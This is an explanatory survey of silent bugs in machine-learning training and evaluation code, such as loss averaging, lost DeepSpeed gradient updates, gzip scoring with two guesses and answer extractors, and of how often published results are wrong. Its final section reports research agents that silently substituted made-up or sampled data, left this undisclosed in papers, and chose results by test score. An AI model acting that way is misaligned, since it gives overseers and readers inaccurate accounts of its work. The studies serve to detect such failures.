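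A small example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, has two texts, one with five tokens and a total loss of 14, the other with ten tokens and a total loss of 19. The average loss over all tokens is (14 + 19) / 15 = 2.2. If each text is its own micro-batch, the separate averages are 2.8 and 1.9, and their mean is 2.35. The gradient also changes, because the first calculation gives every token a weight of 1/15, while the second gives each token in the short text a weight of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, twice the 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 it gives each token in the long text.

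*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes giving each text equal weight as a choice that many people don't realise they are making, and one that can decide whether a model learns to answer concisely or to ramble. The choice is not a mistake in itself, but it becomes a bug when the weighting depends on how many texts fit in memory. Two teams with identical settings but different processors would then train different models, and both would see the loss fall as usual.

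*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault to the code for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Pretraining code packs text into blocks of equal length, so both calculations give the same answer. In later stages, the model learns from questions and responses of varying length, and the fault affects nearly every step.

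In October 2024 Daniel and Michael Han publicized the bug on the blog of Unsloth, a maker of training software, and Hugging Face published a post about fixing it. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a language model with an openly documented training process, reports running into the bug independently. The team noticed a performance gap between models trained with their own software and models trained in other settings, such as on a different type of chip. They traced most of the gap to the way Hugging Face's Transformers library averaged the loss, and switched to summing the losses instead, which removes the problem. A team with only one implementation would have had no such gap to notice.

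After the fault was publicized, two other widely used training programs, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still contained it when Limozin and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

### Updates that never reach the weights

Limozin and colleagues also found a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed, a library that OpenRLHF and several other programs use. To save memory on the graphics processor, DeepSpeed can move the optimizer, the part of the code that changes the weights, to the computer's main processor. It must then copy the accumulated gradient there too. From September 2024, the code did this only for the first micro-batch. The graphics processor correctly added up the gradients of the later micro-batches, but the sum never reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches, for example, seven eighths of the computation had no effect.

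The loss still fell because a fraction of a batch gives a noisier estimate of the same gradient, and models are normally trained on noisy gradients. The reported size of the gradient was too small, but a researcher would need to know the right size to notice.

The opposite bug may have affected Moto, a model for controlling robots. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that Moto's training program erased the accumulated gradient just before adding the last micro-batch, so each step drew 512 samples but learned from only 128. When the researchers tested this mechanism on a toy model, the update exactly equaled the last micro-batch's gradient. They had not confirmed the problem with Moto's developers.

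Other bugs stop particular parameters from ever changing. PyTorch computes gradients from a record of the operations that lead from each parameter to the loss. If a line of code converts a parameter to an ordinary number and builds the next step from that number, the record breaks and training cannot update the parameter. *torchtest2* (2026) includes a real case, a model that describes data as a mixture of clusters. Its code rebuilt the cluster centers from an ordinary number, so training could not move them. In a larger model, the remaining parameters can partly make up for the frozen ones, so the model learns only somewhat less than it should.

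Rounding can have the same effect. In bfloat16, a number format that saves memory, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. If this happens at every step, the weight never changes.

Such problems rarely show up in the loss. *Plumbline* (2026) covers 32 silent problems in the training of language models, at least 16 of which occurred in runs that passed checks for normal convergence. Those checks were the first to reveal 21 problems, but only one of these was silent, because the checks mostly catch faults that stop, stall or destabilize a run. An update can also be too large without any visible sign. When the code spread DeepSeek-V4-Flash over eight processors, it summed one gradient across them twice, so some of the weights received gradients eight times the correct size.

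### Faults in the library

DeepSpeed's users had not written the faulty line, and most had no reason to read it. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* was the first systematic study of such bugs. Its researchers reviewed 1,168 problem reports for Keras and a related library, TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. These affected the design of models, their training and their later use. The researchers sorted the bugs into seven scenarios and four levels of impact, and the developers they surveyed generally agreed that such bugs do significant harm.

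PyTorch's compiler also has silent bugs. It rewrites a model to run faster, and the rewritten model should give the same outputs as the original. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) narrowed 2,542 reports from two years to 116 confirmed silent bugs that made a compiled model give wrong outputs.

About 38% of these bugs were in how the compiler optimizes individual operations, 34% in how it handles memory, and 20% in how it translates the original program. The most common specific type, at 22%, involved operations that overwrite a value in place. When two variables refer to the same memory, changing one should also change the other. The compiler often failed to preserve this link, so the compiled model could keep using an outdated value. Other bugs appeared only with unusual settings or extreme numbers, or when someone recompiled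 a model after its internal state had changed, so a quick test on ordinary inputs would miss most of them.

Wrong outputs from the compiler accounted for 19.2% of the reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, and compiler crashes accounted for 19.6%. Silent bugs are less likely than crashes to be reported, and these figures don't measure how many experiments a compiler bug has affected.

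Training on many processors creates further opportunities for error because the processors must exchange partial results in the right order. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs from the histories of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two packages for training large models, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In a typical case, the code left out the step that adds up the processors' partial sums, so each processor used its own partial sum as the total.

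Reading a model's definition seems to be a poor way to find silent bugs. The evaluation of *torchtest2*, a tool that checks models before training, included 27 real silent bugs from two collections. Only six were of a kind that a check on the model could detect. The rest were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, data loading, communication between processors or the library itself. The sample is small and contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

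### Scoring code that pairs the wrong things

One of those 27 bugs was in the calculation of accuracy. To score a model, a program should compare each prediction with its own label. But if the predictions are stored as a column and the labels as a row, PyTorch compares every prediction with every label and returns a table. The average of that table is a number between 0 and 1, so it can be mistaken for the accuracy.

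Suppose 10% of the test cases are positive and a model classifies every case correctly. A randomly chosen prediction then agrees with a randomly chosen label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, so the program reports 82%. For a useless model that always answers "negative", the program reports 90%, because 90% of the labels are negative. Both numbers are believable, but they rank the useless model above the perfect one.

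### Two guesses in the gzip classifier

A scoring error also helped a very simple method appear to beat a neural network. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, proposed classifying texts with gzip, a standard program for compressing files. Texts on the same topic share words and phrases, so they compress better together than unrelated texts do. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

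(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The classifier finds the k training texts nearest to a new text and assigns the most common label among them. It needs no training. The team reported that it outperformed BERT, a neural network with 109 million parameters, on all five datasets that differed from BERT's own training text, including three news collections in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili. More than 1,500 people bookmarked the code within days of the paper's publication at a conference in 2023.

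The experiments mostly used k = 2, so the classifier has to choose a label when the two nearest texts have different ones. The scoring code instead counted the answer as correct if either label was right, which amounts to allowing two guesses. A classifier couldn't do this in practice because it would need to know the correct label.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the score with ties broken at random. The original code counted a test text as correct if either of its two neighbours had the right label. When only one does, a random choice between the two labels is right half the time on average. With this correction, the score on the Kirundi news fell from 0.905 to 0.807. The drop is half the share of texts with only one correct neighbour, so that share was about a fifth. Opitz also tried k = 1, where no ties can occur.

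| News dataset | gzip, either label counts | gzip, random choice | gzip, k = 1 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| Kirundi | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.858 | 0.879 |
| Swahili | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

With either correction, gzip scores lower than BERT on all three, though only slightly in Kinyarwanda. On a fourth dataset, Filipino texts about dengue fever, the test data appeared to be identical to the training data, so the score could not show how well the method classifies new texts. Opitz did not retest the fifth dataset.

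The original claim was partly right, because simple methods can compete with BERT when labels are scarce. With only five labeled examples per category, the k = 1 version of gzip still beat BERT in Kinyarwanda (0.340 against 0.240) and Swahili (0.426 against 0.396), though not in Kirundi. But a plain classifier based on word counts scored much higher than both, at 0.461 in Kinyarwanda and 0.639 in Swahili.

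The paper prints the classifier in about fifteen lines of code. Those lines choose a label without using the correct answer, so a reader who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The code that scored the experiments introduced the two guesses.

### Answers that the scoring code cannot find

A language model writes its answer somewhere in a longer text, so a program called an extractor has to find the answer and compare it with the answer key. If the extractor misses a correct answer, it marks the model wrong.

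*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, May 2025) examined seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. In most of them, the model's reported score before training was well below what others had measured. One paper reported 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test, while several other groups had found about 64%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu attributed the low scores to a range of settings, including answer formats and the code that reads answers.

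A reader reasonably objected that better scoring might add the same 15 points to the trained model, in which case the gain would be real. Settling the question would require scoring both models in the same improved way. The critics agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. The reader concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

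Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran such a comparison on other publicly released models. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model gave the same answer inside a typeset box. An extractor that reads only boxes counted the second answer and missed the first. Over 500 science questions, the measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with one that accepts either form.

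Lyu repeated this for four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. The models' training was in mathematics, and the three multiple-choice tests covered other subjects. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers. Separate language models also read a sample of the responses, without the answer key or the extractors' results, and their readings gave a share of 77%.

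The figure doesn't apply to every model or to published scores. Lyu generated new outputs and paired them with extractors that the original developers may not have used on these tests. For a larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the share was only about 2%, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked to.

Extraction errors can also make it look as if training damaged a model. In a pilot with a Llama model, training moved the answers to places that Lyu's own extractor does not read, and the extractor recorded a loss of 19 points. An extractor published by OpenAI searches for a line starting with "Answer:", which Lyu's instructions to the models had not requested. It gave the trained models exactly 0% in most of the comparisons it could score. A score of 0% is easy to recognize as an error, but a 19-point loss is harder to catch because it resembles the forgetting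 that can follow training on a narrow subject.

### The same fault in the baseline and in the new method

Most experiments report a difference between two scores. Suppose a fault lowers the baseline's score by b points and the new method's score by n points. If the new method's true advantage is g points, its measured advantage is g + b − n. The following illustrative figures show how a six-point fault changes the measured advantage, depending on where it occurs.

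| True advantage | Fault affects | Baseline score | New method's score | Measured advantage | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline only | 48 | 54 | +6 | False positive |
| +3 | New method only | 54 | 51 | −3 | False negative |
| +3 | Both equally | 48 | 51 | +3 | Correct |

Using the same code for both sides of a comparison is therefore a good precaution, but it works only if a fault in the code lowers both scores by the same amount. In Lyu's study, the same extractor scored both models, but the comparison was still wrong because the models wrote their answers differently.

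The bugs that Limozin and colleagues found created the first situation in the table. Developers usually teach a language model to reason first by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, and then by reinforcement learning. Several recent papers proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard sequence. But their baseline results came from software containing the DeepSpeed and averaging bugs, whether they trained the baselines themselves or copied the results from other papers. The new methods ran in a different program that does not use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug, the more damaging of the two, lowered only the baseline results.

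Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs one at a time and trained each version three times. The average score of the supervised stage on six tests rose as follows:

| Version of the baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Independent program | 53.8 |

The averaging bug alone changed the score by 0.8 points, about as much as the variation between runs. The lost updates caused nearly all of the effect. With the first stage repaired, the standard sequence scored 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best of the five mixed methods. On a Llama model with less mathematics in its original training, the gap was much larger, 43.7 to 21.5.

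One weak baseline was due to a poor choice of settings rather than a bug. The paper behind that best mixed method had trained its baseline with a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times lower than the other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues used the other papers' settings, the baseline rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and the method's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. The method still did best on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9 for the repaired standard sequence. Mixing might also help a model that has first gone through a correct supervised stage, but none of the papers had tried that.

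If a team had instead run a mixed method through DeepSpeed and compared it with a sound baseline, the same faulty line could have hidden a real improvement, much as the word2vec bug hid the strength of CBOW. Such errors are harder to find afterward because a team that sees no gain will often drop the idea without publishing, whereas a false gain appears in a paper, where others can repeat the comparison. The disappointing result does give the team a reason to look for a bug first, which it wouldn't have if its baseline scored too low.

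## How common silent bugs are in research by people

Nobody has measured how many published machine learning results are false because of a silent bug. The cases in the previous section show that such errors get published, but not how often. Researchers have measured several related quantities, which are easy to confuse with one another.

### Four quantities

The number of bugs per program includes harmless ones. The share of papers with any error includes papers whose only mistake is a mistyped equation. The share of papers that fail to reproduce includes only those whose results another team tried and failed to obtain. The share of papers whose main conclusion is wrong matters most to people who plan to act on the research, but it is the hardest to measure.

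Suppose, for illustration, that 100 papers have 300 bugs in their code and that 80 of the papers contain at least one error. In ten of those 80, an error makes the main conclusion false. Another team tries to reproduce all 100 papers and fails for 40, mostly because files are missing or the software is out of date. The same papers have an average of three bugs each, an error rate of 80%, a reproduction failure rate of 40% and a false conclusion rate of 10%.

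The ten wrong papers need not be among the 40 failures, because rerunning an author's code also repeats the author's bugs. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* raises this possibility and notes that a bug may improve the reported result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the data and code are available and the analysis is correct. Under the narrower definition, which requires only that the same code give the same numbers, a paper with a bug can still count as reproducible. They also stress that a failure to reproduce doesn't prove a claim wrong, since the evidence may only be insufficient or the claim may hold in fewer circumstances than stated.

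### Why collections of bugs give no rate

In the studies of software libraries in the previous section, silent bugs made up 6.6% of the problem reports for Keras and TensorFlow and 4.6% of those for PyTorch's compiler. These figures can't be converted to a rate per experiment because nobody counts how many experiments people run with those libraries.

Collections also omit every bug that nobody noticed, so a library with many reported silent bugs may just have more careful users.

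### Leakage in fields that use machine learning

The longest-running count concerns data leakage in fields that use machine learning as a tool. In a 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, drawing on 20 reviews in which researchers had criticised work in their own fields. The journal version a year later counted only 294 papers, from 22 reviews. By May 2024 their online list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. The drop to 294 was probably due to stricter counting. The preprint included all 62 papers from a radiology review and all 30 from a computer security review, while the online list includes 16 of the radiology papers and 22 of the security papers.

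Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound. A complete search is difficult because different fields have different names for the same mistake, and most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, they call the figure of about 650 papers a vast underestimate. They also suspect that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work.

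The list also gives the number of papers examined for 20 of the 41 reviews. Together, these 20 reviews covered 1,014 papers and found leakage in 560 (55%). The share varied widely between reviews, as some of the larger ones show.

| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | 68% |
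| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

The two radiology reviews differ by a factor of three, so the result depends heavily on which papers reviewers select and what they count. Without the law review, the combined share falls to 48%.

Even 48% is probably too high for science as a whole, because the list contains only reviews that found leakage. Reviewers may also choose literatures they already distrust. But a reviewer who doesn't read the code will miss leaks that are visible only there, as in the civil war papers.

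Leakage does not always change a conclusion. Normalizing all the data before the split, for instance, usually has almost no effect. Kapoor and Narayanan traced the consequences themselves in only one field, civil war prediction. They reviewed 12 papers and found leakage in four, and the main findings of all four were invalid. But the sample is tiny, and the four errors were not independent, since three of the papers used data whose missing values had been filled in with the same faulty method.

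### Mistakes in the text of AI papers

The online list leaves out research on machine learning methods themselves. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample of that research, with 2,500 papers published from 2018 to 2025 and drawn at random from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, listed objective mistakes in each paper, such as a wrong calculation or a table that contradicts the text. In a second pass, the same model removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

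The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The second figure soon appeared in a headline in China, 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, as the share of top publications with problems. The figure includes papers with any error, and most of the errors were small.

Few of the mistakes the checker flagged were bugs. It read only the PDF of each paper, not the code. Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics or formulas, 31% in the text, 9% in tables and figures, and 5% in cross-references. A silent bug would usually be impossible to detect from a PDF, because the table would show the same number that the faulty code printed.

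The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% in TMLR, or about 27% of the whole sample. Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter how a reader interprets them, or cause confusion that is not obvious. One paper, for example, said a dataset contained 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Both the checker and a human reviewer marked this as substantive because it could mislead readers, which is a much weaker standard than requiring a false conclusion.

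The researchers tested the checker by examining all 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers, and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, while the checker had marked 76 as substantive, with 62 in common. The two classifications were therefore close, though far from identical. The researchers had picked only papers with at least one flag for a substantive mistake, so the precision could be different in other papers.

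The checker also missed mistakes. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so this is only a rough guide to how many it missed in the main sample.

The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of this, because the conference began to require appendices in the main PDF in 2024. But the average also rose when the researchers gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper.

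### Discrepancies between papers and their code

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had an AI agent compare each paper's claims with its code (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). They could obtain code for 87 of the papers. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Eleven machine learning researchers evaluated 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and another 8.3% to be trivial.

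This is the closest available estimate of bugs per program, but most of the discrepancies were not bugs. The agent mainly found that code was missing or did something other than what the paper described. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could locate for every result it traced. It also found many technical bugs and serious methodological problems. A mismatch between paper and code can do harm too, because readers may credit the score to the wrong method, as they might have with Gensim's word vectors.

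Madeleine Udell, a researcher in mathematical optimization at Stanford, ran a similar audit on her own work. In Udell (2026), *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, she describes a bug in a benchmark her group had built. The code assumed that the two classes in every dataset were labeled −1 and +1, but some datasets used 0 and 1, or 1 and 2. A program that tells the classes apart by sign treats them as one class if both labels are positive. The error spoiled 10 of the benchmark's 66 test problems.

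Udell's group has since audited 50 papers from two optimization journals and collected 1,105 candidate findings. One paper claims that a method is 2.5 times as fast as its rival, but the timings released with it show a factor of 1.32. Another tests a method for filling in missing data, but only on the entries used to fit the method. Udell doesn't convert these findings into an error rate, because authors and experts have yet to judge them. She argues that estimating prevalence requires a representative sample and a more exhaustive audit to serve as the standard. Both Bianchi and colleagues and Iversen and colleagues have a representative sample but no such audit.

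### The ICML 2026 reproductions

From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, ran a public challenge to reproduce as much as possible of the research from ICML, another leading conference. Participants chose papers and directed coding agents to test their main claims one by one. The agents recorded their work in public logbooks, and a language model graded each claim.

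*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) gives the organizers' results. The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%.

Some of the errors were real, and at least two resemble the silent bugs in earlier sections. In one paper, the loss function in the code differed from the one in the theory. In another, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, distorted the evaluation. Other agents found a flawed theorem. Authors whom the organizers contacted have confirmed several findings and started corrections.

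The 23% includes every paper with at least one failed claim, even if that claim is minor and all the others hold, so it is not the share of papers with a wrong conclusion.

The agents also often tested something smaller than the original experiment. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* allowed them to run a scaled-down version, and to replace a paper's language model with a similar open one when the model was not the paper's contribution. A method that helps a large model may not help a small one, so an agent could get a negative result even though the paper was right about the large model.

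Silent bugs in published papers are hard to catch partly because reproducing the work is expensive. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had AI agents check the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, the median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and for 17 papers it exceeded $100,000.

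The agents also make mistakes of their own. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 NeurIPS papers and one result to reproduce from each. Even when a paper's code, data and trained weights were published, the best agent succeeded with only 14 of 34 papers (41%). In 76 of the 400 runs, an agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range. The researchers could not tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper was responsible. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so participants in the ICML challenge may have had better agents.

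Repeated attempts add to the problem, and the challenge produced about three logbooks per paper. Suppose an agent wrongly reports a true claim as false 1% of the time. If a paper has five true claims and is attempted three times, there are 15 chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. More than half of the 23% could then be false alarms. The organizers did recheck every reported falsification, according to Salunkhe and colleagues, and Abid's post acknowledges that some were wrong.

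In Abid's count, different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. If all of these are among the 23% of papers (about 510) with a falsified or contested claim, then roughly 270 papers, or 12% of all those counted, had such a claim but no conflict between teams. Some of these may show no conflict only because a single team tried them.

But a contradicted falsification can be correct. In a forum thread started by ProCreations, who had come second in the challenge, another user counted the public verdicts again. Other agents had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations's agents had falsified. One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested 2/3 and found that the statement failed. The other agent mostly tried values between 0.1 and 0.5, where the statement held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence.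 The user considered the falsification the better experiment in this case, and concluded that a verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper.

So the challenge must have missed errors as well. An agent that runs a paper's code inherits its bugs, and a small or short test may not reach the conditions under which a claim fails. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too limited. The sample was also not random, since participants picked the papers, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) offered a prize for the best falsification.

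### Why reproduction rates differ so much

SAI's results look much worse than the challenge's. Its agents completed 105 reproductions of papers from the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. Only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced, and another 26 had between 40% and 80%. 程 gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five claims to check.

Wrong results were only one of the causes. Some code lacked essential files or depended on software that no longer worked, and four papers relied on AI models that had since gone offline, so nobody can now repeat those experiments. SAI also found real discrepancies. One paper's selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

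An earlier effort had a much higher success rate. Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the original code, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. Machine learning papers probably did not become eight times less reliable in seven years. The standards were similar, since Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held. But he wrote his own code, so a broken or incomplete release did not count against a paper, whereas SAI's agents ran the released code. A reproduction rate depends too much on the reproducer's method, skill and budget to be converted into a rate of wrong conclusions.

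### How many main conclusions are wrong

These studies leave a wide range of possible rates for silent bugs in research on machine learning methods. Authors have acknowledged errors in several of the 2,226 papers in the ICML challenge, which is well under 1%, and not every such error affects a main conclusion. Two very different checks flagged a possibly important problem in about a quarter of papers (23% in the ICML challenge and 27% in the sample of Bianchi and colleagues). Most of those problems probably don't change the main conclusion. But the true share of papers with important problems could be higher than a quarter, because a checker that reads PDFs cannot detect errors in code, and an agent that reruns faulty code repeats its errors.

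A reasonable guess is that 5% to 20% of these papers reach a wrong main conclusion because of an error in the code, the mathematics or the design of the experiment. The lower figure assumes that about one in five flagged problems makes the main conclusion wrong and that hidden errors add little. The higher figure would require most flagged problems to do so, or a substantial number of errors that neither check could find. Nobody has measured how often flagged problems change the main conclusion or how common the hidden errors are. Silent bugs would cause only some of the wrong conclusions, and none of the studies shows how many.

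The share could be higher in the applied fields on Kapoor and Narayanan's list, where reviewers found leakage in about half of the papers they examined. If leakage overturned the main conclusion in only one in five of the affected papers, that would be about 10% of all the papers examined. If it did so in every affected paper, as in the four civil war papers, the rate would be about 50%, but that is an extreme case because many leaks change a score only slightly. Neither figure can be assumed to hold in fields that nobody has checked, and much of this leakage comes from flawed study design rather than from bugs.

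## How common they are in experiments run by AI agents

A research agent is an AI system that writes experiments, runs them, and reports the results with little human help. Agents' errors are easier to study than people's in one respect, because researchers can give many agents the same task and keep every file and log they produce.

An agent can produce a misleading result by making an error in its code, misreporting a number it computed correctly, or gaming the metric. Most studies measure only one of these problems, so their percentages are not comparable. The percentages also depend on the models, and some studies tested agents from early 2025 while others tested agents from the fall of 2026.

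### Defects in ordinary software

The most recent evidence on coding errors comes from general software rather than experiments. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao et al., November 2026) introduced Foresight-SWE, a test built from the histories of 35 open-source projects. Patel, Liao and colleagues selected 212 cases in which a developer's change introduced a defect that a later change repaired. The median time between the two changes was 88 days, so these defects had got past the projects' own reviewers.

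Each agent received the project's code and a description of the original change, but no hint of the defect. The researchers then ran one set of tests for the stated task and another for the defect. On average, the 11 models solved the task in 60.7% of cases but solved it without the defect in only 14.8%, so about three quarters of the working solutions failed the tests for the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved the task without the defect in 24.5% of cases, and the worst did so in 6.1%. The models included GPT-5.6 but not the newer GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

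One task was to swap two steps in a Python library. Users often supplied a function that returned a generator, a Python object that can be read only once. In the new order, the code read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. A one-line change prevents this, but all 11 models failed the case.

The models mostly struggled to notice the defects. When researchers described the defect to five of the models and asked them to repair it, they succeeded in 91.2% of cases. Without the description, the same five had solved the task and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases. Telling agents at the start to consider unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 18.4% to 31.6% but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.0% to 13.7%.

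In 129 of the 212 cases, the defect produced a wrong result without raising an error. The agents solved the task and avoided the defect in 12.5% of these cases, compared with 18.5% of the cases that did raise an error.

None of these figures is a rate of bugs per change, because Patel and colleagues chose only changes in which a human developer had introduced a defect. A random sample would include many changes with no trap. The original developers would have scored zero on the same test, so the results aren't evidence that agents write worse code than people do. They do show that passing a task's tests is weak evidence that an agent's code is correct. Bugs are probably even more likely to go unnoticed in experiment code, which often has few tests and no community of users to report a defect months later.

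### Substituted data and selection on test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for flaws in experiments themselves. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. The language models behind these systems are now old. For instance, The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code.

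The researchers invented a new task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems had to design a method that learns the rule from labeled examples. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they could set up situations in which they knew what an honest result would look like.

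To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the test labels had leaked into training. Across 20 projects per system, they found no case in which either system trained on the test data.

The AI Scientist v2 did report scores above the limit, 100% three times and 97.5% once, but for a different reason. It had been told how to load the full dataset, yet it often used a small sample or generated its own data instead. Luo and colleagues found such substitutions in 7 of the 40 projects, five from The AI Scientist v2 and two from Agent Laboratory. Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the substitution, and some of the others didn't either. In one case the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping, so a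 temporary shortcut had apparently become the final experiment.

A score of 100% is obviously an error if a fifth of the labels are wrong, but it looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know about the wrong labels. One of the Agent Laboratory projects was even harder to catch because its made-up data produced a score of 66%, below the limit of 70%. The researchers found the substitution by inspecting the project's records.

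Both systems also selected their results by test score. Each system produces several candidate experiments, and a scoring component picks the one to develop or report. The researchers gave this component sets of five candidates in which the same candidate had the best training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the order of the test scores. A component that ignored the test set would have made the same choices both times. The table shows how often each system chose the candidates with the best and worst training and validation scores, over 200 trials in each condition.

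| System | Candidate | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The effect is the same as when a human team chooses a model by its test score. It comes from the design of the systems, which show the test results to the component that makes the choice, so a better language model in the same system might not remove it.

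Other choices were arbitrary without being clearly self-serving. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets for its evaluation, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see earlier methods' results, and 18% when it could not. Given two equally valid metrics, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs with one ordering, but usually reported both when the order was reversed. The researchers found no sign that either system picked metrics to make its results look better.

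### How much a finished paper reveals

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an auditor could detect these flaws. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws (poor choice of datasets, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selection on test scores), and half of each set had the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the flaw was present in each project. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about what guessing would achieve, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%.

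Leakage and misuse of metrics rarely appeared in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them into existing projects by hand, which may have made them easier to find. Even with the logs and code, the auditor also wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the flaw. If 10 of 100 projects had a particular flaw, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

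### Experiments that drift from the plan

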